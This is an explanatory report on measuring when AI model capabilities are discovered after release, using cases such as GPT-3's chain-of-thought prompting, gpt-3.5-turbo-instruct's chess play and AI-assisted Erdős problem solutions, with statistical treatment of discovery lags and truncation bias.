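# Measuring when AI capabilities are discovered after release, and how large the findings are

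## What counts as a capability found after release?

A large language model is a program that learns to predict the next word by training on a very large body of text. It can then answer questions, translate or write software. Developers don't program these abilities individually. They train a model, test it, and describe what they found when they release it. Users then keep finding abilities that the launch documents left out. The best-known evidence about these discoveries is an anecdote, but researchers could measure how long they take, how large they are and how soon they run out.

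While OpenAI was training GPT-3, which it released in 2020, its staff noticed skills they had not planned for, such as speaking Italian and writing Python code. After the release, they learned from a user's tweet that the model could also build websites in JavaScript. Dario Amodei, a former vice president of research at OpenAI who later co-founded Anthropic, told this story at a conference in February 2023. He said you have to "deploy it to a million people before you discover some of the ..." a model can do. He also worried that he could make a model that was very good at cyberattacks and not know it. De Vynck, Lerman and Tiku's *Microsoft's AI chatbot is going off the rails* (2023), a Washington Post story that another newspaper reprinted as *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you*, reported both remarks.

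The Post did not name the user. The most likely candidate is Sharif Shameem, co-founder of a small software company. His tweet of July 13, 2020 is preserved in a repost titled *OpenAI's GPT-3*. Shameem had built a tool that turned a description of a page layout into JSX, a notation JavaScript programmers use for layouts. According to Business Insider, one description began with "the google logo, a search box, and 2 lightgrey buttons". It is a guess that Amodei had this tweet in mind, but the date and content fit.

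It is less clear what the tweet revealed. OpenAI's staff already knew that GPT-3 could write simple Python programs from short descriptions, as the company reported in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), and Amodei told the investment firm a16z that the Python was what had really surprised him. If we count "writes code" as the capability, the discovery happened inside the company and the tweet added little, but if we count "builds a web page from a description", it happened in July 2020. Either unit is acceptable, but the totals will be meaningless if a list switches between them.

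In this report, a post-release capability finding is an ability of a model that was first publicly recorded after the model's release. The definition relies on public records because outsiders can't check when a company privately learned of an ability. A skill that staff noticed during training but never wrote up therefore still counts as a post-release finding when a user publishes it.

Surprises of this sort are normal for the technology. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) explains that a model's average error at predicting text falls in a regular way as developers scale it up, but the specific skills that come with the improvement are hard to foresee. Ted Sanders of OpenAI similarly said that training can be "more discovery than invention" when explaining the company's thin release notes (quoted in Willison, 2024).

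### The terms

A checkpoint is a saved version of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts (GPT-3 has 175 billion). Anyone who runs the same file next year is running the same checkpoint. A product name doesn't reliably identify a checkpoint. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. Its maker can swap any of those parts without changing the name.

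Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do. The New York Times' *Meet GPT-3. It Has Learned to Code (and Blog and Argue)* (2020) describes a simple case. Jordan Singer, a product designer, gave GPT-3 a few plain-English descriptions of phone apps, each with the matching code for the design program Figma. GPT-3 could then write such code for new descriptions, usually with a tweak or two. The examples in the prompt were enough to get this result without changing the checkpoint. Elicitation can also mean giving a model tools, more computation, or a little extra training (light fine-tuning).

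A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Without one, a model asked to book a train ticket can only write about booking it, but the same checkpoint can try to buy the ticket if a scaffold passes its output to a web browser and feeds the resulting page back.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a fixed way of scoring them. In HumanEval, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, a model writes short programs from written descriptions and is scored on whether they work.

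A token budget is the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) a model may read and write on one attempt. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models solved about 8% of the narrow hacking tasks in its test suite only once the budget reached 10 million tokens or more. A tester who stopped at 5 million would have recorded that the models could not solve those tasks.

A time horizon expresses a model's scores as human working time. A model with a time horizon of two hours at 80% reliability succeeds four times in five on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The horizon depends on the test set-up. AISI computes its 80% horizons for hacking with a simple scaffold and a cap of 2.5 million tokens, on tasks of at most 12 hours. Two models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, succeeded almost every time on even the longest tasks, so the tests give almost no upper bound on their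 horizons. The Decoder reported, from AISI's later figures, that raising the token cap lengthens the horizon of an unchanged model.

### Why a success proves more than a failure

A model that passes a test has the ability, at least under the conditions of the test, but a failure is much weaker evidence that the ability is missing, because many other things can make a model fail. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of an agent (a model running in a scaffold) hitting a CAPTCHA, a rate limit or a button that doesn't work properly. Even a single wrong answer to a mathematics question may come from chance variation in the output, an ambiguous question or grading software that misinterprets the reply, according to *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026). Small changes to a prompt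 can also change the result a great deal, and nobody can try every prompt, so it is hard to say that a model can't do a given task. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) made that point a year after GPT-3 came out.

GPT-3, for example, scored 0% on HumanEval, even though OpenAI's own staff had watched it write simple programs and Shameem and Singer had built tools on it. Someone who had only that score would wrongly conclude that GPT-3 could not program.

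A run of failures can be weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. If a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of seeing no success in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at one in a thousand, a hundred attempts will all fail about 90% of the time, and it takes roughly 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of at least one success. Rates this low do occur. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Amodei described how the probability of a correct sum climbs from one in a million to one in a thousand long before a model visibly learns to add. Even 3,000 failures limit the success rate only for the prompt, scaffold and budget that the tester used, and the rate may be quite different with another prompt.

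The same formula makes sense of the remark about a million users. Suppose that one user in 100,000 would happen on a given ability. A thousand testers then have about a 1% chance of finding it, while a million users are almost certain to. (Real users copy one another and real testers look harder than the average user, so the figures are only illustrative.)

Successes also need careful interpretation. Kapoor and colleagues note that when benchmark questions leak into training data, a high score may reflect memory more than skill, and that in long real-world tasks, a human who steps in to help may have done the hard part. They also warn that a single success under favorable conditions shows that a task is feasible but is little evidence of what a typical attempt would produce. "The ability is present" is therefore best read as "this checkpoint, with this elicitation, succeeds at a rate above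 zero". Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue in *Frontier Lag* that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation is only a claim about a test configuration.

### Which findings belong together

The GPT-3 websites came from a task nobody had publicly tried. Dynamically Typed's *One month in, GPT-3-powered OpenAI API demos take the web by storm* describes another, in which a user had GPT-3 turn "My apartment had mold and it made me sick" into the language of a legal complaint. Such capabilities go unnoticed until someone thinks to try the task. GPT-3 could presumably have done both tasks on its first day.

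A higher score on a known task is a different sort of discovery, because people had already tried the task and thought they knew how well the model did it. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) describes an early image generator that users already knew could make pictures. They found that the pictures were markedly better when they added "generated by Unreal Engine", a reference to a video-game graphics program, to their requests.

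*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes an example from medicine. In a 2024 randomized trial, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than physicians with conventional resources, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the conventional group. A follow-up trial used the same model, case descriptions and scoring, but had the clinician and the model assess each case separately before the model wrote a synthesis of the two assessments. Clinicians' accuracy rose to between 82% and 85%, compared with 75% with conventional resources. The improvement was in how well clinician and model performed together, so the finding is as much about how GPT-4 was used as about GPT-4 itself.

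Another kind of finding is a new result, such as a proof of an open mathematical conjecture or a previously unreported security flaw in a browser. A new result may not reveal a new ability. If a model can already prove theorems of a certain difficulty, it will solve an open problem of that difficulty once someone has it try one and pays for the attempt, so the date of the proof mostly reflects when someone did that. Once the proof is public, it can also enter the training data of later models, and then nobody can cleanly repeat the experiment on them. For these reasons, any count should list new results separately, even though they are the most impressive entries.

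A skill that appears because the model changed can look like a finding, but it should not be counted as one. When the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine began to insult and threaten people in February 2023, The Washington Post reported that Microsoft had already updated the service several times since its launch. A skill that someone first saw in Bing in the second week might not have existed in the first. Similarly, Codex, which OpenAI made by training a GPT model further on public code from GitHub, solved 28.8% of HumanEval, where GPT-3 had solved none. This large difference between two models does not show that GPT-3 already had the skill. The boundary is not sharp, because light fine-tuning counts as elicitation and at some point fine-tuning stops being light. A reasonable working test is whether the extra training could plausibly have taught the skill or only prompted the model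 to use it.

A fall in price does not count as a capability found after release either. Kapoor and colleagues had an agent build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The run cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on writing the app and the rest on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. A later team that checked less often could report a fortyfold saving with no change in what the model can do. Price does matter indirectly, because more people try a task when it costs less.

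A claim should not be discarded just because it fails to replicate. Long real-world trials typically consist of one run, often described only by the experimenters. If a second group tries and fails, the original success may have been a mistake, or it may have been real but with a low probability of success on each attempt. Others can tell these apart only if the experimenters publish the full log and the number of attempts. Otherwise, a catalog can at best mark the entry as doubtful.

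### Lag, size and rate

The discovery lag is the time from a model's release to the first public record of a given ability in that model. For the GPT-3 web pages, the lag depends on which event counts as the release. Measured from OpenAI's paper, which came out in May 2020, it is between six and ten weeks. It is only a matter of days if release means the date outsiders got access, which MIT Technology Review placed just a week before its July article, *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good*. Dating has other biases too, and the most serious is that it leaves out abilities nobody has found yet.

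The basic measure of size is the elicitation gain, which is the change in a fixed checkpoint's score on fixed tasks when only the elicitation changes. If *S*(*c*, *e*) is the score of checkpoint *c* under elicitation *e*, the gain is *S*(*c*, *e*₂) − *S*(*c*, *e*₁). The medical trials allow a rough version of this calculation. Access to GPT-4 raised scores over conventional resources by 2 points in the first trial and 7 to 10 in the second, so the new way of working added perhaps 5 to 8 points, though this comparison is uncertain because the trials involved different clinicians. Points on one test do not convert into points on another, so some researchers restate gains as the extra training computation that would have produced the same improvement. The formula can't be applied to a task nobody had tried, because the earlier score is unknown, and assuming it was zero would make every new idea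 for a prompt look like an enormous gain.

The rate of new findings is the slope of the discovery curve, which plots the cumulative number of distinct findings against time or search effort. The choice between time and effort matters a lot. Many GPT-3 demonstrations appeared in the summer of 2020, just as OpenAI was giving more people access, so a curve that looks steep when plotted against time may have had an ordinary slope when plotted against the number of users. A curve may flatten because there is little left to find or because users have moved to a newer model.

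The tests that developers run before release mostly use prompts chosen for being difficult, severe or adversarial, so their results may not match behavior in ordinary use, according to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). It proposes simulating realistic conversations with the new model, predicting how often it will misbehave, and checking the prediction against real traffic after launch. This should work well for common behavior, but an ability that one user in 100,000 would stumble on will seldom turn up in the simulation. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) held that no known procedure could rule out such surprises. Its example was GPT-3, which users found could reason through a problem in written steps, an ability its developers had not known about.

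A developer's test result is therefore a lower bound on what a model can do, as *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues, and developers need to know how far the model's actual capabilities exceed it. If elicitation gains after release are usually small, a developer can add a safety margin to the score and proceed. If new capabilities are usually discovered within weeks, releasing the model to a limited group first would catch most of them while the developer can still withdraw it, but not if discovery usually takes years. A developer cannot withdraw a model whose weights anyone can download.

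## How can the time to discovery be dated?

A discovery lag is the time between two dates, and both are often debatable. The start date could be when training ends, when staff first use the finished model, when selected outsiders get a preview, or when anyone can sign up. The end date could be when somebody first gets the model to do the task, when somebody first posts about it, when a paper measures it, or when a second group repeats the result.

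The best pair of start and end dates depends on the question. A developer deciding how long to test a model before launch would want the time from when its staff get access to their first success. Outsiders can usually measure only the time from release to the first public record, and a release can have several dates.

The time to discovery for GPT-3 depends on which stage of its release counts as the start. OpenAI (2020) launched its API, the service through which outside programmers send text to its models, on June 11, 2020. People had to request access, and the company described the launch as a private beta "rather than general availability". VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research* lists Reddit and Quizlet among the organizations that had already piloted the service. Shameem's web-page tweet of July 13 came 32 days after the launch and some longer, unknown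 time after the first pilots. It also came before general release, so measuring from general release gives a negative lag. (MIT Technology Review's July date for outside access may reflect a later batch of invitations.) June 11 is probably the most useful start, because from then on people whom OpenAI had not picked could at least apply.

### Step-by-step prompting of GPT-3

GPT-3 usually failed at arithmetic with several steps if it had to answer straight away, but did much better when the prompt led it to write out its working first. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern suggests in *NN Inner Monologue* that the written steps may serve as working memory, since a model like GPT-3 has none apart from the text it has already produced. Accuracy on each step also matters, because a model that gets each step right with probability *p* gets all *n* steps right with probability *p*^*n*. For a five-step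 problem, raising *p* from 90% to 99% raises the chance of a correct answer from 59% to 95%.

Gwern dates the discovery to July 2020. Early users of the API and of AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on GPT-3, found that the model could solve problems it otherwise got wrong if they set up a fictional dialogue in which a character worked through them. In *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly*, a surviving account posted on the forum LessWrong, a player describes getting GPT-3 to explain how to add up a list recursively and then carry out the procedure, with one copy of the model taking the next number and another keeping the total. The player estimated that a patient person could reproduce this in an hour, but reported almost quitting several times while looking for prompts that worked.

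These reports are good evidence of when a capability was discovered, but poor evidence of how large the finding is. The post gives no success rate. One commenter who pasted the opening question into the game got a muddled answer. Another worried that people will tend to share the examples where it is hardest to see how much of the work the human did through the prompt, though this commenter thought there was only a little of that here.

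Academic papers came later. Reynolds and McDonell published the prompt "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps" in February 2021, but did not measure it across a range of tasks. Wei, Wang and colleagues published *Chain of Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* on January 28, 2022. They put eight solved problems in the prompt, each with the reasoning written out, and the model then reasoned in the same way about a new problem. Their main results came from a Google model with 137 billion parameters that the public could not use, but they also found a large improvement with GPT-3 on two sets of arithmetic problems.

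In May 2022, Kojima, Gu and colleagues showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that the solved examples were unnecessary. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write its reasoning, and then used a second prompt to extract the final answer. The model's accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of word problems such as working out the bill when 15 people eat at a restaurant and the 8 children eat free. On GSM8K, a harder set, it rose from 10.4% to 40.7%.

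| Where the clock stops | Lag from June 11, 2020 | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Users' reports, July 2020 | 3 to 7 weeks | GPT-3, through the API or AI Dungeon |
| Reynolds and McDonell's prompt, February 2021 | about 8 months | GPT-3 |
| Wei and colleagues, January 2022 | about 19½ months | mainly an unreleased Google model, with a check on GPT-3 |
| Kojima and colleagues, May 2022 | about 23 months | mainly text-davinci-002, with a check on the original GPT-3 |

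The choice of row matters for policy. In *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, Matuschak counts 19 months from the GPT-3 paper to the chain-of-thought paper (20 by the calendar) and suggests that it may be impossible to evaluate models reliably before release. If the July 2020 reports count, users found the trick within weeks, and a modest preview period might have been enough to find it. But it took the papers to show that the trick works on many kinds of problem and how much it helps, and a modest preview would not have been long enough for that. A good record would include the dates of both the first public report and the first measurement.

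The lag from release to the first public record is three to seven weeks. People still argue about whether the researchers got the idea from the game's players, but the answer doesn't change that date. Recognition can come much later than either date. A reader's comment under the LessWrong post links to an April 2026 article in The Atlantic about the episode.

### Which checkpoint produced the scores?

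The famous jump from 17.7% to 78.7% did not happen on the model that OpenAI launched in 2020. It happened on text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had fine-tuned on data running up to June 2021, released in March 2022 and later classed as GPT-3.5. For that checkpoint the lag to Kojima and colleagues' paper was about two months, and step-by-step prompting was already older than the model. Fortunately, Kojima and colleagues also tested the original GPT-3, which the API called davinci, and an intermediate version. These are the percentages of MultiArith problems that each model got right:

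| Prompt | davinci | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 3.3 | 8.0 | 17.7 |
| Question plus "Let's think step by step" | 19.0 | 47.8 | 78.7 |
| Eight examples with answers only | 8.1 | 14.0 | 33.7 |
| Eight examples with written reasoning | 44.3 | 36.8 | 93.0 |

On the original 2020 model, the phrase added 15.7 points, about a quarter of the 61 points it added on text-davinci-002. Examples with written reasoning helped the original model more, adding 36 points over examples with answers only. Comparing the original model's 3.3% with the headline 78.7% would give a gain of 75 points, most of which came from OpenAI's later training.

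The same mistake can occur within a single paper. Wei and colleagues asked models to join the last letters of several words. With step-by-step examples, davinci scored 28.4% and a later text-davinci model scored 55.8%, and a reader could easily call both GPT-3. A revised paper can also include scores that are newer than its first version. The abstract of the April 2022 revision reports 58.1% on GSM8K. This result came from PaLM, a much larger model that Google first described publicly that month, so the score should not be dated to January.

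We can only assume that davinci was the same file from its launch until Kojima and colleagues ran it in April and May 2022. OpenAI said at the launch that it was constantly upgrading its technology.

The baseline also needs checking. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, step-by-step prompting seemed to raise text-davinci-002's score from 12.7% to 54.8%. But when Kojima and colleagues prompted the model with "The answer is", it scored 54.3% without any reasoning, so almost all of the gain came from the poor way the original answers were collected. The problem was much smaller on MultiArith, where the same change raised the baseline only from 17.7% to 22.7%.

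### Chess in less than a day

OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on Monday, September 18, 2023, according to *Playing chess with large language models* (Carlini, 2023). At 11:27 p.m. UTC that day, the programmer Slatton (2023) posted that the model could play chess at about 1800 Elo, the rating of a strong club player. It had beaten level 4 of the chess program Stockfish, which Slatton put at about 1700, and lost respectably to level 5, at about 2000. Slatton's prompt imitated the written record of a grandmaster game, and the model continued it by supplying the next move.

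Another user reported the same result within four hours. Someone else wrote code to have the model play 150 games against Stockfish and 30 against GPT-4, and found that 99.7% of its 8,000 moves were legal. By Friday, Carlini had connected the model to the chess site Lichess and tested it on several thousand puzzles. It solved only about half as many puzzles when the moves leading up to the position were legal but implausible, so the ability depends on a prompt that looks like a real game.

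So the lag for this checkpoint was less than a day, and a replication followed a few hours later. People were unusually well prepared. Slatton had already tried to make GPT-4 play, using long instructions and descriptions of the board, and had published the failure, so the task and an opponent were ready when the new model was released. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT*, an earlier post, had put a correctly prompted ChatGPT at around 1000 Elo, well above what videos of its illegal moves had led people to expect.

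The discovery looks less sudden if we consider OpenAI's models in general. In the same thread, Slatton came to accept an earlier claim by Boris Power of OpenAI that GPT-4 played at about 1800. In a message quoted there, someone gives the same rating and regrets that nobody seemed to have published anything on it. Some people apparently knew of strong chess play in a related model before September 18, when anyone became able to check. OpenAI also had reason to expect strong play. Willison (2024) quotes a December 2023 OpenAI paper according to which GPT-4's training data included chess games, all by players rated 1800 or higher.

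### Why recent discoveries look fast

The time to discovery was 20 months for GPT-3 and less than a day for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, but two cases can't show that discovery is speeding up, particularly when one is dated by a paper and the other by a tweet. Even a long list with consistent dates could falsely suggest a speedup because of truncation. An ability enters the list only after someone has found it, so the list omits abilities of recent models that will take longer to find.

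Suppose that the true lags follow an exponential distribution with a mean of *μ* = 12 months. This means that each undiscovered ability has the same chance of turning up in any given month, however long it has already waited. Now look at a model *w* months after its release. The share of its abilities that people have found by then is

1 − e^(−*w*/*μ*).

To get the average lag of those found so far, weight each lag *t* by its probability density, (1/*μ*)e^(−*t*/*μ*), and add up from 0 to *w*. Integration by parts gives

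∫₀^*w* *t* (1/*μ*) e^(−*t*/*μ*) d*t* = *μ* − (*w* + *μ*) e^(−*w*/*μ*).

Dividing by the share found and simplifying gives

average observed lag = *μ* − *w* / (e^(*w*/*μ*) − 1).

With *μ* = 12 and *w* = 3, that is 12 − 3/0.284, or about 1.4 months. With *w* = 24, it is 12 − 24/6.389, or about 8.2 months.

| Months since release | Share of abilities found | Average observed lag, in months |
|---|---|---|
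| 3 | 22% | 1.4 |
| 6 | 39% | 2.8 |
| 12 | 63% | 5.0 |
| 24 | 86% | 8.2 |
| 36 | 95% | 10.1 |

In a hypothetical example where discovery follows the same process for every model, someone today averages the discovery lags recorded so far for models released 24, 12, 6 and 3 months ago. The averages fall from 8.2 months for the oldest model to 1.4 for the newest, so discovery seems to have become nearly six times as fast. Next year the newest model's average will have risen to about 6 months, and an even newer model will have the low average.

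In principle we could estimate the true mean from the observed one by inverting the formula, but this hardly works with a short window. When *w* is much smaller than the true mean *μ*, the average observed lag is always close to *w*/2. After three months, a true mean of 12 months produces an average of 1.44 months and a true mean of five years produces 1.49, a difference of about a day and a half. With 100 findings, the standard error of the average is about 0.09 months, so an observed average of 1.44 is compatible both with a true mean of 5 months and with one too long to estimate.

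Comparing models over equal windows is safer. If we count only findings from each model's first three months, the false acceleration disappears. But this excludes all the slow discoveries, which matter most for estimating how long a dangerous ability can stay hidden. The example also assumes exponential discovery times for convenience. The chance of a discovery probably drops as users lose interest in an old model, which would make the slow tail longer than in the example.

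### Reporting delay

The public record also lags behind the discoveries. Academics take months to run controls and write a paper, security researchers may hold back a finding until someone has fixed the flaw, and a company may keep a finding secret to gain an advantage. Some findings are public from the first day, but only in a forum or a game's chat logs, where nobody compiling a list would look. For example, GPT-3 users had been discussing step-by-step prompting for a year and a half before Wei and colleagues' paper.

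If the mean time to discovery is still 12 months and reporting adds an independent delay, also exponential, with a mean of 2 months, then three months after release users have found 22% of the abilities but the record contains only 11%. At 24 months the figures are 86% and 84%. The record therefore lacks half of what users have found in the newest model, but hardly any of what they have found in the older one. Readers will think discovery is speeding up if they look at average lags, or that new models hold fewer surprises if they count findings. Both conclusions could be wrong because the record for newer models is still incomplete.

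### What a fixed list of tasks adds

Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with waiting times, has a standard way to account for events that have not happened yet. In a drug trial, a patient who is alive at the end is recorded as having survived at least that long, which statisticians call a censored observation. This works because the researchers know how many patients they enrolled. A list of discovered AI abilities leaves out the undiscovered ones, and nobody knows how many of those a model has.

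Researchers can supply the missing number by fixing a list of tasks before release. Say they choose 100 tasks that the model can in fact do, and that people find the right elicitation at the same rate as before. After three months they have 22 successes, with an average lag of 1.44 months, and 78 tasks that have each gone three months without one. For exponential lags, the estimate of the mean is the total waiting time divided by the number of successes:

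(22 × 1.44 + 78 × 3) / 22 ≈ 12 months.

The standard error is about 2.6 months, so even this short study gives a usable answer. With only a list of 100 findings from the same window, researchers could not distinguish a discovery time of 5 months from one of decades. Researchers who don't want to assume an exponential shape can use the Kaplan–Meier method on the same data to estimate the share of tasks still unsolved at each point in time.

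The list of tasks has to predate the discoveries. Adding a task because a user has just succeeded at it reintroduces truncation. Old benchmarks and collections of open mathematical problems can serve as ready-made lists. MultiArith dates from 2015, so in June 2020 a researcher could have asked how long it would take someone to get GPT-3 to solve 40% of it. Kojima and colleagues' 44.3% met that standard in May 2022, and Wei and colleagues' test may have met it that January. The players' reports of July 2020 would not have counted, because they included no score. With a fixed list, the end date tends to be the first measurement rather than the first anecdote, which makes lags longer but easier to compare.

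A harder problem is that the model may be unable to do some of the tasks at all. If that is true of 50 of the 100, about 11 successes will arrive in three months, and the same formula will give a mean of 26 months instead of 12. The number of solved tasks eventually levels off at the number that were possible, so only long observation can distinguish abilities that are hard to find from abilities that are absent. Developers often withdraw a model before that happens.

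### Calendar time or exposure?

Measuring the time to discovery in months counts every month equally, though people search much harder in some months than in others. Few people could try GPT-3 in the summer of 2020. OpenAI started its academic program with what it called a very limited number of researchers, and by the time it licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft that September, it had received tens of thousands of applications for the API (OpenAI, 2020). AI Dungeon players could use GPT-3 without waiting for API access, which may be why some of the early reports of it working step by step came from the game.

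Exposure is the amount of searching people have done. If each relevant attempt has a chance *q* of revealing an ability, finding it takes 1/*q* attempts on average, regardless of how quickly people make them. With *r* attempts a day, the average lag is 1/(*q* × *r*) days. An ability that takes 100,000 attempts to find on average will take about 100 days at 1,000 attempts a day, but only 2.4 hours at a million a day. Since later models tend to reach many more users at launch, their calendar lags should be shorter even if their abilities are just as hard to find. Unlike the effect of truncation, this acceleration is real. It matters to a developer who wants to know how soon the public will find an ability, but it does not mean that testers have become better at finding it.

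No unit of exposure is perfect. The number of users is the easiest to find out, but it counts someone who asks one question the same as someone who runs an agent all night. The number of attempts fits the formula best if we count only attempts at the task in question, because requests for recipes don't test whether a model can play chess. Counting tokens accounts for the length of the work, but ten million tokens could be one long attempt or ten thousand short ones, with very different chances of success. Usually only the developer has the logs to count any of these properly.

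The two historical cases seem more similar in effort than in calendar time. Slatton needed a prompt style, a chess program and a few games. The AI Dungeon player needed some sessions of persistently rewriting prompts, and thought that others could repeat the result in an hour. Both succeeded, but a proper measure of exposure would also count everyone who tried the same things and gave up, and there is no record of them.

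## What do catalogs of dated discoveries show?

The simplest way to study post-release findings is to list the ones people have reported, with the model and date for each. Probably the most careful such list covers the Erdős problems, more than a thousand questions that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed in papers and letters before his death in 1996. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, has been collecting them on a website since 2023, and Terence Tao of UCLA keeps a wiki page on AI's contributions to them. In early August 2026, Bloom's collection held 565 solved problems and 652 open ones, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*.

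Tao's page lists new solutions by AI separately from old solutions that people found in the literature with AI's help. It also lists formalizations, which are proofs rewritten in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check them. The page warns that the problems differ enormously in difficulty, that "open" may only mean nobody has searched the literature properly, and that people rarely report failed attempts. These warnings matter a great deal for any calculation based on the dates.

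### What an entry should record

Problem 728, about when certain numbers divide others, shows how much detail a catalog entry needs. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price solved it with GPT-5.2 Pro. Barreto then checked the logic with Aristotle, a tool from the startup Harmonic, and another member of the site's forum had ChatGPT write up the result. If the entry named the model only as "ChatGPT", nobody could calculate the lag from the model's release. The date is also slightly uncertain, since Quanta Magazine and The Decoder give January 4, 2026, and Tao's page gives January 6.

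The catalog also needs a rule for what to include. On Christmas morning, ten days before they solved 728, Barreto had posted a proof of problem 333, calling it the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved fully autonomously and that no human had solved before. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had published a resolution in 1977. Problem 333 therefore belongs in a catalog of problems that AI solved while Bloom's site listed them as open, but not in a catalog of new mathematics. Either rule would work, but the compiler has to choose one before looking at the results.

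The evidence for a catalog entry can be strong in one respect and weak in another. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Tao co-wrote, stresses that a computer's acceptance of a proof shows only that the formal statement follows from the axioms. Someone still has to check that the formal statement means the same as the original problem and that the result is new. The survey recommends that each record include the exact statement, the model and its tools, the resources used, what humans contributed, and the history of reviews.

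That history can change quickly. OpenAI published results on 372 open problems on October 6, 2026. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others by October 10. A copy of the list made on the first day and never updated would still include the three withdrawn proofs.

Catalogs also usually lack replication rates (how often a fresh attempt with the same model and prompt succeeds) and records of failures. Barreto and Price gave the models batches of problems, and we would learn nearly as much from a list of the problems the models didn't solve as from the list of those they did.

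### Lags from the dated entries

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025 and GPT-5.2 on December 11. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. With these dates, we can calculate lags for the best-documented cases:

| Finding | Model | First public record | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| First old solutions to Erdős problems found in the literature | GPT-5 | September 29, 2025 | 53 days |
| A cluster of further literature finds | GPT-5 | October 13, 2025 | 67 days |
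| Proof of problem 333, which Erdős had already resolved | GPT-5.2 | December 25, 2025 | 14 days |
| Full solution of problem 728 | GPT-5.2 Pro | January 4 or 6, 2026 | 24 or 26 days |
| Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture | Claude Fable 5 | July 19, 2026 | 40 days |

All of these are under ten weeks. That is partly truncation, since slower discoveries with the newest models can't be in the table yet.

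Averaging the lag over entries would also be a mistake. The October 13 finds used the same ability as the September 29 finds, so they add no information about how long that ability took to discover. If one literature find had come on September 29 and nine on October 13, the average lag per entry would be 66 days, although the ability was discovered after 53.

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps built from polynomials. It says that if a map's determinant, which measures how much the map stretches space near each point, is the same nonzero number everywhere, then another polynomial map can undo it. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented an explicit counterexample in three dimensions and said he had discovered it using Fable 5. The evidence is unusually good because anyone can calculate the map's determinant and check that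 two different inputs give the same output. The conjecture was also on the mathematician Stephen Smale's 1998 list of important problems, so it wasn't selected because an AI had solved it.

The lag is less certain than the mathematics. It is unclear whether Alpöge had access to Fable 5 before June 9. If he did, the search may have taken longer than 40 days, although the time from release to the public record would be unchanged. Anthropic had given selected organizations access to a closely related model, Mythos Preview, in April, and nobody knows whether that model could have found the same counterexample two months earlier.

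Many of the most impressive results are not post-release findings, because they were announced before the models were released. OpenAI used an internal model to disprove Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and announced the result on May 20, 2026. Its ten further results of August 1 came from a model it had not yet released. So did the 372 results of October, which OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes to an "internal frontier model". A catalog therefore needs to record who had access to the model on the day of the discovery. Otherwise, readers will tend to assume that the public had the model and made the discovery soon after its release.

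### How many attempts failed?

Adamczewski and Bloom quote Tao's complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not", which leaves the total number of attempts unknown. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, noticed this gap in OpenAI's August announcement. The company said it had spent less than $2,000 on each of the ten problems, but it didn't say how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them.

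A few groups have reported how many problems they gave to AI models. In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind reported running the company's Gemini model on 700 problems from Bloom's site. The model produced four new solutions and found nine forgotten ones. In May, another DeepMind team reported that its agent had settled 9 of 353 formal statements. Adamczewski, of the research group Epoch AI, and Bloom chose 68 conjectures that Bloom considered especially hard and interesting. They gave each of five models one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. In October, OpenAI said that it had given its model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). According to Leech and colleagues,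 63% of the 372 published results, or about 234, are full solutions, and another 27% solve special cases.

| Search | Tried | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, January 2026 | 700 problems | 4 | 0.6% |
| DeepMind, May 2026 | 353 formal statements | 9 | 2.5% |
| Adamczewski and Bloom, GPT-6 Astra | 68 hard conjectures | 2 | 2.9% |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | about 4,000 problems | about 234 | about 6% |

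GPT-6 Astra produced the fewest solutions and OpenAI's October result over a hundred times as many, but their success rates differ only about twofold, and GPT-6 Astra was working on problems that Bloom had picked for difficulty. The rates aren't strictly comparable, because the searches differed in both budget and problems. Counting statements can also mislead, since the nine from May belong to only seven Erdős problems, four of which Adamczewski and Bloom regard as unambiguously resolved.

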